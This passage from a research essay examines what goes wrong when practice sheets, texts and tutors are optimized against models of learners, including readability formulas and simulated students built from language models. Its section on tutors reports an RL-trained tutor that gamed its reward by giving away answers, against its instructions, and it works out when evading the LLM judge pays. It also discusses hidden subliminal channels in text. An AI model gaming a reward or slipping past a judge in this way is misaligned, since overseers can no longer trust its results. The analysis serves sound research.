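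The theorems apply to a program designed to teach with as few examples as possible. A generator with a fixed number of practices doesn't have to decide when to stop, and if its model overestimates the learning rate equally for every word, its ranking of sheets may change very little. The ranking is more likely to be wrong when some words are harder than others and the model treats them all alike.

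Atkinson tested this on people, with 30 students in each condition. The model-driven condition that reached 79% on the delayed test used five separate parameters for each word, 420 in total, which Atkinson estimated from a pilot study. Another condition used the same model with one set of five parameters for all the words, and its students reached only 54%. That was better than random order but slightly worse than letting students choose for themselves. So the model's structure alone was not enough to improve on the students' own judgment. Both versions also assumed that all students learn alike, and Atkinson expected further gains from dropping that assumption.

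### Omitted causes

Atkinson listed several influences that the model ignores, including motivation, relationships between words, and short-term memory. Ignoring an influence doesn't necessarily mislead a generator. For example, English speakers could easily confuse *Kirche* (church) with *Kirsche* (cherry), but the model treats every word as separate, so putting the two side by side on a sheet doesn't affect its score, and the generator may do it only by chance. The danger is greater when a change that raises the score also does harm through an influence the model ignores.

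The **order** of practice is an example. In the three-state model, practice is as likely to make a temporary word permanent ten seconds after the last practice as ten minutes after. Practicing other words in between can only return the word to unlearned. If a temporary word is more likely than an unlearned one to become permanent, as in the earlier example, the model therefore scores back-to-back repetitions highest. Two practices in a row give a 0.25 chance that the word is permanent, compared with 0.22 if half the temporary words return to unlearned between the two practices.

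People generally show the opposite pattern, remembering more in the long run when repetitions are spread out. Hermann Ebbinghaus described this spacing effect in 1885. A learner who sees *Fluss* twice in a row can answer the second time from short-term memory, and the repetition then brings little benefit a week later. A generator free to set the order would still bunch the repetitions together.

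Atkinson's program could not do this. It had to choose each word from one of seven lists in a fixed rotation, with about 20 seconds per trial, so more than two minutes had to pass before a word could return. The model therefore did well under a procedure that kept the search away from one of the model's errors, and it might not do as well with a generator that lacks that restriction.

**Fatigue and motivation** affect how much of a sheet a learner completes. In the three-state model, adding a practice to the end of a sheet never lowers the predicted test result, because permanent words stay permanent. A generator will therefore fill all the available space unless the designer penalizes study time. The prediction also assumes that the learner finishes the sheet. Atkinson's students spent about two hours in a laboratory and knew to expect a test. They made the most errors during practice in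 the most effective condition, and a child working alone at home might well give up when getting that many answers wrong.

**Prior exposure** can make the material seem more effective than it is. Atkinson recruited students who had never taken a German course, and the model has a separate parameter for the chance that a student already knows a word. Without that parameter, fitting the model to people who had already seen *Haus* and *Buch* would make those words look very quick to learn. A generator free to choose the vocabulary would then fill the sheet with words that learners already knew. If the vocabulary is fixed, the harm is smaller because the sheet only wastes some practices on familiar words.

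### Surface measures in place of comprehension

The memory models above do not take the wording of a sheet as input, but readability formulas use wording in a crude way. They count features of a text to predict how difficult people will find it. Publishers have edited books to score well on these formulas for decades, so there is a long record of what happens when writers optimize a text against a simple model of the reader.

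*Conceptual and Empirical Bases of Readability Formulas* (Anderson and Davison, 1986) describes a formula that Vogel and Washburne published in 1928. It was based on 700 books that 37,000 children said they had liked. Its predictions of the reading score needed for a book correlated at 0.85 with the average scores of the children who had read and liked it. The formula adds 0.604 points for every word in a 1,000-word sample that is not on a list of the 10,000 most common words. An editor who replaced ten such words with common ones would lower the predicted score by about six points, whether or not children understood the book any better.

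Most later formulas use only sentence length and word difficulty. *Why Readability Formulas Fail* (Bruce, Rubin and Starr, 1981) reports that some American states would not consider a reading textbook series unless it met a formula's criteria, which gave publishers a strong reason to tailor their text to the formula. One passage about forest fires originally explained that a tree "will heal its own wounds by growing new bark" over the burned part. The adapted version ended the sentence after "wounds" and added a new one beginning "It will grow new bark." By the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the school grade a reader needs, this change lowers the text from about eighth grade to about third. But the reader now has to work out that the tree heals by growing bark, which the original stated outright.

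Davison and Kantor (1982), in *On the Failure of Readability Formulas to Define Readable Texts*, compared four texts written mainly for adults with versions adapted for less skilled readers. Some changes that appeared to serve a formula, such as splitting complex sentences, made the text harder to understand. The adaptations worked best when the adaptor wrote conscientiously for the reader instead of aiming for a particular readability score. Davison and Kantor based these findings on a close analysis of the texts and called for experiments to find out what makes a text readable.

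Anderson and Davison describe two experiments that tested readers. In the first, Charrow and Charrow rewrote jury instructions with simpler words and shorter sentences to improve their readability scores. People recalled these versions no better than the originals, and in some cases worse. Another rewrite made the sentence structure match the content more clearly. It barely changed the scores, but people recalled and paraphrased the instructions significantly better. In the second experiment, Beck and colleagues revised two children's stories to clarify ambiguous pronouns, unfamiliar concepts and the connections between events. The revisions raised the predicted difficulty by a full grade, yet both skilled and less skilled third graders remembered the central parts of the stories better.

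These results fit causal Goodhart. A text full of rare words is usually about an unfamiliar topic, and Anderson and Davison argue that the topic causes most of the difficulty. Replacing the words leaves the reader just as ignorant of the topic. In several experiments, researchers replaced between a sixth and a third of the content words with harder synonyms, and vocabulary accounted for an average of only 4% of the variation in comprehension. Shortening sentences can even remove useful information. "I moved the switch. The lights went off" could mean that moving the switch turned off the lights, or that someone moved it because the lights had gone off. Joining the two sentences with "because" makes a longer sentence but shows which meaning is intended.

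The formulas' high correlations also depend on comparing very different texts. One study, which used texts of widely varying difficulty, accounted for 80% to 85% of the variation in students' responses. When other researchers repeated it with seventh graders and texts suitable for their grade, the figure fell to between 20% and 40%. A formula may therefore separate a first-grade primer from a physics textbook well but help little in choosing between two versions of the same explanation, which is the choice a generator has to make.

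Bruce and colleagues list the conditions under which the formulas could be valid. One is that the text is "honestly written," meaning that its author was trying to communicate rather than to satisfy the formula. Training a generator on the score violates this condition.

More sophisticated measures have not solved the problem. *Readability Formulas, Systems and LLMs are Poor Predictors of Reading Ease* (2025) compared all three with records of readers' eye movements while controlling for differences in content. Reading ease is also a form of performance during reading rather than a measure of retention, so a generator rewarded for an accurate measure of it could still produce explanations that people read smoothly but remember poorly a week later.

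## Errors of language models and neural networks used as stand-in students

A language model has billions of weights and no equations that state its assumptions, so researchers look for its errors by comparing its results with those of real people on the same task. Many studies have found mismatches this way, but far fewer have shown exploitation, in which training pushes a generator toward artifacts that score well because of a mismatch. The clearest demonstration involves math tutors that learned to give away the answer.

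### Students that already know the material

A language model told to act like a beginner in German can already translate all 40 words on the practice sheet. It gives wrong answers only because it was told to, and it may stop giving them too soon. If it translates *Fluss* and every other word correctly after a single appearance, a sheet that shows each word once gets a perfect predicted score. The generator would then give each word too little practice, as it did when the memory model ignored forgetting. If learners had the same 10% chance of recalling each word as in that example, they would remember about four of the 40 words a week later.

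Leaving out the role-play, as Macina and colleagues did, doesn't make a model a beginner either. If a student model solves a certain math problem 30% of the time, its attempts are independent, and the tutor only marks them right or wrong, the model will reach the correct answer within three attempts 66% of the time and within five attempts 83% of the time. The tutor would seem very effective, even though a child with a misconception would probably make the same mistake all five times.

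Scarlatos and colleagues measured how often simulated students make the same mistakes as real students. They used online chats in which trained tutors helped middle-school students with multiple-choice math problems. Each simulator read a real conversation up to some point and wrote the student's next message, which the researchers compared with the student's actual message. In the table, "type of message" means a category such as answering a math question or asking for information. The last column covers only messages in which the real student made an error.

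| Simulated student | Same type of message | Both right or both wrong | Same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 50% | 59% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5 mini, prompted, with reasoning | 58% | 59% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 67% | 57% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned, then trained on preferences | 68% | 58% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4.1, given a summary of the whole dialogue | 51% | 68% | 18.7% |

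The prompted models match the fine-tuned ones in the third column mainly because they usually answer correctly, as real students do. They almost never reproduce a real student's error. Even when GPT-4.1 was given a summary of the student's behavior in the conversation it was imitating, it made the same error less than a fifth of the time. Three evaluators with experience in math teaching or tutoring checked a sample and found the same ranking, with matching errors in 4% of cases for prompted GPT-4.1, 6% for the best fine-tuned model and 24% for the model with the summary. Part of the gap is unavoidable because no simulator could predict everything a student will type, and nobody knows how high a perfect simulator would score.

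Fine-tuning helped most with style. Real students wrote 4.1 words per message on average, the best fine-tuned model wrote 2.3, and GPT-4.1 wrote 10.9 even with an example dialogue to follow. Scarlatos and colleagues also estimated how much each message should change a tutor's view of what the student knows, and sorted the changes into five equal groups. The best fine-tuned model scored 0.88 out of 1 for matching the real student's group, and prompted GPT-4.1 scored 0.81. A simulator that always landed in the middle group would score about 0.70, so both scores are less impressive than they look.

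The fourth row of the table suggests a risk in optimizing the simulator itself. After fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model further to raise its average score across all their measures. Most scores rose slightly, but the share of matching errors fell from 6.6% to 5.3%. The researchers suspect the model had produced too few matching errors for the training to reinforce. They also caution that a simulator trained on scores from another language model can learn to fit that model's mistakes, and they recommend that human experts check the result.

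If a simulated student seldom makes the mistakes that real students make, the generator gets little reward for addressing them. For example, an explanation that clears up a common confusion about negative numbers scores no better than one that ignores it if the simulated student never had that confusion.

### Tutors that give away the answer

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a math tutor with reinforcement learning and measured what it did to earn its reward. The tutor started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the student was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both small open language models. They worked on 10,000 problems that the student solved between 1% and 60% of the time on its own. After a dialogue of up to 16 turns, the student answered the problem several times with the whole conversation in view. The main part of the tutor's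 reward was r_sol, the share of these answers that were correct.

A third language model judged each conversation for two faults, giving away the answer and being unhelpful. If it accepted the conversation on every count, r_ped was 1, and otherwise 0. The full reward was

r = r_sol + λ(r_ped − 1)

so the tutor lost λ points whenever the judge objected. The researchers trained separate tutors with different values of λ and tested them on 500 new problems. A judge from a different model family, Gemma3-27B, counted how many conversations gave away the answer.

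| Tutor | Gain in student's solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, training roughly tripled both the student's gain and the share of conversations that gave away the answer. Tutors trained with low penalties gave away answers even when their prompts told them not to. Some stated the solution outright, and others reduced the problem to a fragment like "2+3=?" that left the student nothing to work out.

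A short calculation shows how large the penalty has to be. Suppose that giving away the answer guarantees a correct response, that the judge notices with probability q, and that honest tutoring succeeds with probability p. Giving away the answer earns 1 − qλ on average and honest tutoring earns p, so cheating pays whenever

λ < (1 − p) / q

With a perfect judge and a penalty of λ = 0.5, giving away the answer still earns the tutor more reward than honest tutoring on every problem where honest tutoring works less than half the time. At λ = 1 it no longer does, unless the judge misses some giveaways. On a problem where honest tutoring works 10% of the time, even λ = 1.5 is too small if the judge catches fewer than 60% of giveaways. The tutor can therefore earn more reward by finding giveaways that the judge doesn't recognize, which makes the judge another proxy to exploit.

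The results don't vary smoothly with λ. The tutor trained with λ = 1.0 gave away more answers than the one trained with 0.75, and Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues warn that this kind of training can be unstable. In one version of the setup, they removed r_sol from the reward, so the tutor was trained only to satisfy the judge. It gave away only 3.4% of answers but raised the solve rate by only 7.6 points.

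The penalty may harm student success less than Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest when they describe their results as a trade-off between student success and good teaching. Raising λ from 0 to 1.5 lowered the gain by 15 points on the proxy score, but many of those points probably came from a student model copying an answer from the text, so losing them would not hurt real students.

The student model may have predicted immediate performance quite well, since a child who has just read the answer can also write it down. The mistake was to reward immediate performance as if it were learning. Macina and colleagues later used a transfer test that hid the tutor's words, which largely prevents this shortcut. Neither experiment involved real students. The demonstration shows that training led to heavy reliance on the shortcut, but not how much less a person would have learned.

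### Students that cooperate too readily

Real students misread instructions, leave things out and get annoyed. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 language-model simulators with 451 real people, although in customer service rather than teaching. The people played customers of an airline or an online shop in 165 tasks, such as changing a flight or returning a product, with GPT-5.2 as the agent helping them. The simulators then played the same customers with the same agent.

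The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. Zhou and colleagues call this "easy mode." The simulators tended to give all the relevant details at the start, whereas a real customer might just ask for help with a return and wait for questions. When something went wrong, the simulators politely tried another approach, while people were more likely to complain. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. Only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's.

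To combine such differences into one number, the researchers built an index from 0 to 100. It averages six scores, four for behavior, one for how closely the agent's success rates match on tasks of similar difficulty, and one for how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's. Each behavior score averages several comparisons of the form

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulator's rate and H is the human rate. For GPT-4o's politeness this gives 100 × 2 × 15.3 / 64.3, or about 48. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an overall index of 76.0. Separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably more realistic.

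Telling a simulator to behave more like a person didn't solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5 mini on 50 of the tasks, using a prompt based on their findings. Some of its behavior moved closer to people's, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

A tutor trained on these simulated students has little reason to check whether they have followed, because they always reply and usually say what they need. It can write three paragraphs even if a child would stop reading after one. The simulated students also behave alike, which makes the problem worse, because a phrase that gets a good response from one will probably work on all of them. Scarlatos and colleagues found that their fine-tuned students also responded in much the same way whether the real student was terse, talkative or discouraged.

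The four simulators built specially to imitate people had the opposite error, with the agent doing worse with them than with real customers. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complicated instructions. Optimizing a tutor against simulated students with that kind of error would favor spelling everything out several times.

These are mismatches rather than exploited errors, because nobody had trained the agent on the simulators. The participants were also US adults, mostly English-speaking, who were playing a role themselves. The closest evidence of harm from training comes from Suh and colleagues, who trained a chat assistant against a role-playing model. Real people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained version no more often than chance. That fits the explanation that the role-player was too cooperative, but it could have differed from real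 users in many other ways.

### Students that overreact to cues

Teachers use boxes, bold type and hints to direct attention, and a generator can do the same. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) compared how strongly people and language models respond to cues in a game about choosing prizes. The player sees a table of hidden values, with a column for each basket and a row for each type of prize. Revealing a value uses points. The player reveals as many values as seems worthwhile, then picks a basket and receives its total value minus the points used.

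In one version, the game highlighted a randomly chosen row by reducing the charge for revealing each of its values from 3 points to 1. If that row held the most valuable type of prize, it was the best place to start, and people started there 94% of the time. If another row mattered more, people still started with the highlighted row 57% of the time. Most of the models did so far more often, from 83% for GPT-4o to 100% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Three of the strongest models tested, o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did not differ significantly from people. Revealing values in the highlighted row did use fewer points, so choosing it wasn't simply gullible, but people and models had the same incentive.

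Other cues gave less regular results. People chose a particular basket 51% of the time when nothing marked it and 88% when the game offered it as the default. Four models accepted the default every time. When the game suggested a random basket after the player had already chosen, people switched to it 25% of the time. Many models switched 42% to 77% of the time, but o3 Mini switched only 7%. A designer therefore can't correct for cues by scaling down every model's response by the same amount.

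More reasoning often helped. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 accepted a random suggestion at the start of the game 64% of the time, compared with 35% for people, and the gap narrowed as it reasoned more. But in the default version of the game, low reasoning effort cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal effort, and medium effort about 100 times as much. A training loop may question the simulated student hundreds of thousands of times, so it can afford only the cheap settings, at which the model is most easily swayed. More reasoning also doesn't reliably make models harder to sway. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), shopping agents picked a product about 50% of the time without a nudge. When it was preselected, agents without reasoning picked it 92% of the time and agents with high reasoning 86%. But reasoning made agents more susceptible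 to a nudge based on social influence.

On a practice sheet, this error would lead the generator to choose decoration over practice. In the earlier memory example, a third practice raised the chance of remembering a word by 0.14. Suppose a box reading "Remember this one!" takes up the same space and raises the chance by 0.05, but the learner model predicts 0.30. The generator will then replace third practices with boxes, and each replacement will lower the learner's chance of remembering that word by 0.09.

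Cherep and colleagues studied choices in a game, and no generator had trained on the models' reactions, so their results again show only a mismatch. Several of the models are also old now. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh call deliberate uses of this mismatch "mecha-nudges", which are subtle changes in how choices appear that influence AI agents without making the choice materially worse for people. They measure a mecha-nudge's strength in bits and have applied the measure to more than six million product listings on Etsy.

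A cue optimized on a model can still work on people. In an experiment by Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026), an image-editing program repeatedly altered pictures to change which ones vision-language models chose. The edited pictures also shifted people's choices. So a generator that exploits a model's reaction to a cue may be exploiting one that people share. But persuading someone to pick a picture is much easier than getting them to remember a noun, and the result doesn't show that such cues would help anyone learn.

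### Signals that only a machine can use

A neural network can learn from material that would teach a person nothing. In *Generative Teaching Networks* (2019), Kenneth Stanley, Jeff Clune and colleagues at Uber AI Labs trained one network to produce data that would help another learn quickly. The method worked well enough to speed up the search for better network designs. That training did not reward data that makes sense to a person, which was not a failure because the second network was the intended learner. But if a designer used the same kind of network in place of a German student, the generator could also produce sheets that only a network could learn from.

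Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025. They told a language model that it loved a certain animal, had it continue lists of random numbers, and fine-tuned a second model on those lists. The second model often came to prefer the same animal, although the lists contained only digits. The researchers observed this effect when both models started from the same base model, but not when the base models differed.

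Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found further conditions for subliminal learning. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks, weak or absent at very low and very high ones, and disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. Before training, a Qwen model named the wolf as its favorite animal in 8.9% of answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it did so in up to 50.4% of answers when the test used the same opening instructions as the training, but in no more than about 13% when the test left them out.

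This makes subliminal learning a minor risk for most current tutoring experiments. The student models of Macina and colleagues and of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues have fixed weights, so they can't pick up a preference this way. The risk would grow if designers tried to make simulated students more realistic by letting their weights change as they learn. If the generator and the student were also built from the same base model, the setup would meet the main condition that Cloud and colleagues identified. Using different base models would be a simple precaution.

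In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, nobody had trained the first model to pass on its preference. The experiments show that text can carry information that a model picks up and a reader can't see. A generator optimized to raise a learner model's score might discover such a channel, but neither line of research tested this on teaching material meant for people. The nearest result is the improbable, high-reward sequence that Kwa and colleagues built by gradient search.

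### Validity hazards in tutor training

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, which covers work up to August 2026, lists five hazards of training or testing a tutor on simulated students. Two of them, answer leakage and mismatched learning dynamics, overlap with the errors above.

| Hazard | What goes wrong | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fake confusion | The simulator acts confused without a real gap in knowledge, or recovers too quickly | Whether its misconceptions last as long as real students' |
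| Competence or answer leakage | The simulator has knowledge or answers that the student should lack | Whether its answers fit its supposed ability |
| Profile leakage | A description of the student determines the answers directly | Whether changing the description has realistic effects |
| Simulator–judge circularity | The same or closely related models play the student, set the reward or judge the result | Whether the result holds with unrelated models and with people |
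| Mismatched learning dynamics | Single messages look plausible, but errors, requests for help or the speed of learning differ | Whether whole dialogues resemble real tutoring records |

Profile leakage would reward superficial personalization. If the prompt describes a student as a football fan who learns well from sports examples, the simulator may answer correctly whenever football appears in a problem. A generator would then add football to every worksheet for that student, and the predicted benefit would come from the prompt's claim about how the student learns.

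When related models are used to train and judge one another, training rewards whatever they have in common, such as a preference for a certain style of explanation. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues partly guarded against this by using several model families. Their tutor and training judge were Qwen models, but the student was a Llama model and the final judge was Gemma. The final judge's agreement makes it unlikely that the drop in leaked answers was only a quirk of Qwen, but the drop could still reflect a preference that all three families share.

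The evidence for the five hazards is uneven. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* notes that comparisons with real learners directly support the last one, with much of that support coming from the work of Scarlatos and colleagues. The paper also claims that each hazard makes the tutor look better than it is. That is a reasonable default, but the specialized simulators in the customer-service study made the agent look worse than it was with people. In such cases, a designer who discounts every simulated result by the same amount would reject some artifacts that work.

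## How much of a predicted gain appears in people

To know how far to discount a simulated result, a designer needs experiments that report an optimized artifact's effect on both the learner model and people. Few experiments report both. The clearest one used a simple game of choosing between two squares, and most of the predicted effect appeared in people. Research on teaching includes many more trials with real students, but these usually report only the effect on the students.

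### Calculating the simulator gap

The two effects need a common baseline. Suppose the model predicts that learners will recall 27 words from a teacher's practice sheet, b, and 35 from an optimized sheet, x. Learners actually recall 20 and 24. The predicted gain is eight words and the observed gain is four, so half of the predicted gain appeared and the simulator gap is four words. This gap equals the difference between the model's errors on the two sheets:

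[S(x) − S(b)] − [U(x) − U(b)] = e(x) − e(b)

The model overrates the optimized sheet by 11 words, but it also overrates the teacher's sheet by seven, and 11 − 7 = 4.

The share of the predicted gain that appears in people doesn't determine whether the optimized sheet beats the baseline. The sheet can beat a weak baseline even if most of its predicted gain doesn't appear, and an accurate model may predict that it won't beat a strong one.

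### A reward schedule optimized against a fitted network

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, fitted a learner model to people, trained a generator against it, and tested the generator on new people. They wanted to manipulate choices rather than teach, but a designer of practice sheets would follow the same steps.

In the main task, a person chooses 100 times between a square on the left and a square on the right. After each choice, a smiley or sad face shows whether it earned a reward. Before each choice, a program decides whether each square will carry a reward. The program is designed to make the person choose one of the squares, the target, as often as possible. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session, so it can't simply put rewards on the target and never on the other square. Someone who ignored the rewards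 would choose the target about half the time.

The learner model was a small recurrent network of the kind Dezfouli had earlier fitted to people's choices between two snack buttons. It learned to predict the next choice from the records of 484 people who had played under ordinary schedules. The researchers then froze its weights and used reinforcement learning to train the generator, which they call an adversary, to make the network choose the target. At each step the generator received the network's internal state, which summarizes the choices and rewards so far. When a real person played, the network processed that person's choices in the background so the generator could respond to the individual.

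The network chose the target 76.4% of the time, and the 157 new people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, chose it 70% of the time. Measured from 50%, the predicted effect was 26.4 percentage points and the observed effect was 20, so about three quarters of the predicted effect appeared in people. Dezfouli and colleagues say that differences between the two samples of people may explain part of the gap.

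The generator's tactics help to explain why so much of the predicted gain appeared in people. It tended to place rewards on the target when the player was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the player was unlikely to choose that one, so players saw few of the other square's rewards. After a run of rewards had established a preference for the target, the generator rewarded it less often, then more often again if the player switched away. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after trying the other square without success, and the generator placed a reward on the other square just after they had left it. These tactics work on anyone who comes to prefer an option that seems to be rewarded and can't see what the other option would have given, so they don't require a quirk that only the network has.

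The gap was small when the researchers ran the experiment on artificial players instead of people. They generated choices from 1,000 players that followed Q-learning, a simple rule that keeps a running estimate of each option's value and usually picks the higher one. They fitted a network to those choices, trained a generator against the network, and then tested the generator on the Q-learning players. The network chose the target 73.8% of the time and the players 73.4%, so optimizing against a fitted network doesn't have to produce a noticeable gap if the network imitates its subject closely enough. People are harder to imitate than a short formula, and the human data came from fewer than half as many players.

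Using the wrong model reduced the effect much more. A Q-learning player chose the target only 55.2% of the time with the generator trained for people, and the network fitted to people chose it 58.1% of the time with the generator trained for Q-learning. In both cases, less than a third of the effect above 50% remained.

Dezfouli and colleagues tried the method on two other tasks. In the first, people saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for a common shape but not for a rare one, which made up 10% of the total. The researchers fitted a network to data from 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order. The generator then arranged the rare shapes to cause as many mistakes as possible. It received no information about how each person was responding, so this was the closest of the three tasks to a printed worksheet. The generator put more of the rare shapes toward the end, when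 people made more mistakes on them, but kept them spread out, since a cluster might have made people more careful. The 139 new participants made 11.7 errors on average, 23% more than the 9.5 for a random order. Without a predicted number of errors, we can't calculate what share of the predicted effect appeared in people.

The last task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, an investor receives 20 units and sends any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee decides how much to return. The researchers fitted a network to 232 investors who had played with a trustee that repaid at random. They then trained one generator to earn as much as possible as the trustee and another to make the two players' earnings equal. Both succeeded with new investors, 209 for the first generator and 155 for the second. The first generator repaid generously at first, cut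 its repayments once investors trusted it, and returned nothing in the final round. Both generators did slightly worse with people than with the network.

These three successes all concern behavior during the session, and none of the tasks tested anything like recall after a week.

### Rival models and a rule written by hand

The two-square task came from the Choice Engineering Competition. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced the competition to test whether quantitative models could steer people's choices better than psychological rules of thumb. Entrants could submit a static schedule, which fixes all the rewards in advance, or a dynamic one, which responds to the player's choices. About 6 × 10⁴⁶ static schedules give each square 25 rewards, too many to search by testing them on people.

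The announcement included simulations of a designer optimizing against the right or the wrong model. The player was always a Q-learning program. The table gives the share of its choices that went to the target.

| How the designer built the schedule | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized for a Q-learning player | 64% | 70% |
| Optimized for CATIE, a rival model of choice | 53% | 52% |
| By rule of thumb, with the target's rewards first and the other square's last | 55% | not tested |

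A schedule optimized against the wrong model did slightly worse than the rule of thumb. Letting the schedule respond to the player added six points when the model was right and nothing when it was wrong. These figures show how much a wrong model can hurt results, but because the player was a program, they don't show how wrong either model is about people.

For the competition itself, the organizers recruited 3,521 people through Mechanical Turk, assigned each to a single schedule, and paid them one cent per reward. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the winning program, RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick"), which did not optimize a quantitative model. It first rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, so that players could discover a pattern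 and watch it develop. Choosing the other square interrupted the pattern. RaCaS assigned that square's rewards when players seemed committed to the target, and left any remaining ones until the end. People chose the target 69.8% of the time.

The idea came from watching colleagues try early schedules in the lab. They kept saying they had figured out the logic, according to *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the winners. The team then adjusted the program through further informal tests. Their best static schedule, also built on intuition, produced a preference of about 64%, and the winner of the static track did not do significantly better.

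RaCaS did about as well as the generator that Dezfouli and colleagues trained by RL, which reached 70% in their own experiment. No experiment has randomly assigned people to one or the other, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that training against a fitted network worked about as well as a good guess about psychology. The effect size that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report for the competition implies a standard deviation of about 17 points between players. If the 157 people in the earlier experiment varied as much, the "three quarters" of the predicted gain that appeared in people could be anywhere from about 66% to 86%.

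The success of RaCaS also suggests that a model may underrate good schedules, an error the simulator gap can't reveal. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues believe that the pattern itself attracted players, although they can't separate this from a feeling of control or a dislike of uncertainty. Players also found more rewards on the target side, so ordinary learning from rewards probably explains part of the preference. If the pattern did add to the appeal, a model based on rewards alone would underrate patterned schedules. A search against that model would pass over them, so nobody would try them on people or notice the loss. A learner model could likewise cause a generator to miss the best practice sheets, even if the model predicted the results of the chosen sheets quite accurately.

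Shani-Narkiss and colleagues compare RaCaS with the other entries as a group and do not rank the models behind them, so the human results do not show which quantitative model is the best basis for a schedule.

### Images that change a network's answer but barely affect people

An adversarial image is an ordinary picture with small changes, chosen by a search, that make a neural network misclassify it. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested whether such changes also influence people. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph. For example, the photograph might show an omelet, and the search had altered one version to make networks more likely to classify it as a cat and the other to make them more likely to classify it as a truck. People had unlimited time to choose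 which version looked more like a cat. Someone unaffected by the changes would choose each version half the time.

With the smallest changes, which moved no color value by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, people chose the intended version on 52% of trials. A network that the researchers had not used to make the images chose it on 85.3%. Chance was 50%, so the effect on people was 2 points, about 6% of the 35.3-point effect on the network. The effect on people was still statistically reliable, and it grew with larger changes.

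This experiment tested perception, not learning, so its 6% can't be used to estimate how much of a German lesson's predicted gain would appear in people. It does show that checking a design on a second network can be misleading. The images worked well on a network that wasn't used to design them, and a designer who relied on that result would have expected a much larger effect in people than the experiment found.

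Veerabadran and colleagues attribute a small part of the difference to inattention, which pulls people's answers toward 50%. They put more weight on the ways typical image networks differ from people. These networks learn from a much narrower range of experience, are trained only to classify, and usually lack an explicit representation of depth or the feedback connections found in the brain.

The table compares the results that have a number on both sides. All effects are in percentage points above 50%.

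| What the search optimized | Effect on a network | Effect on the intended target | Share that transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for artificial Q-learning players | 23.8 | 23.4 | 98% |
| Rewards for people | 26.4 | 20.0 | 76% |
| Small changes to images shown to people | 35.3 | 2.0 | 6% |

These shares differ too much for a single discount to be right for every kind of artifact. One likely reason is that some searches have more freedom than others. In the two-square task, the generator had only four options on each trial because each square either gave a reward or didn't. An image search can adjust every pixel separately and combine many small changes that affect a network but have little effect on a person.

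### Optimized teaching with real students

The broadest evidence on teaching is a 2019 review of instructional sequencing, which means deciding what a student should do next. It covers experiments that compared a policy optimized with student data against another way of ordering activities. The optimized policies include simple ones such as Atkinson's, which chose the best next word to teach without planning further ahead.

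In 21 studies, at least one optimized policy significantly outperformed every baseline on some outcome, usually a test score or the time students took to master the material. The review gives the total as 36 studies in one place and 41 in another, but 21 is more than half of either. Ten studies found no significant difference, four found that the policy beat some baselines but not others, and another four found a benefit only for lower-performing students. A baseline outperformed the optimized policy in only one study. That baseline was also an adaptive program, and it used a more sophisticated model of memory, although nobody had fitted the model's parameters to data.

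Success depended heavily on what the policy chose. For vocabulary and other sets of separate items, optimized policies outperformed baselines in 11 of 14 studies. When the policy chose between types of activity, such as studying a worked example or solving a problem, it outperformed baselines overall in four of ten studies and helped lower-performing students in four more. When it ordered topics that build on one another, as in mathematics, no study found a clear advantage over all the baselines. Only three of the 15 classroom studies found an optimized policy significantly better overall, though four others found a benefit for some students.

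Many of the successful policies were also compared with weak baselines. Of the 24 studies that the review counts as finding an advantage, either overall or for some students, 17 compared the policy with random ordering or with other optimized policies that had no record of working well. Of the 17 studies that found no such advantage, only six relied entirely on baselines like these. Beating random order doesn't show that a policy would beat a good teacher's plan, though random order isn't always a poor choice, since it spaces out repetitions of a word.

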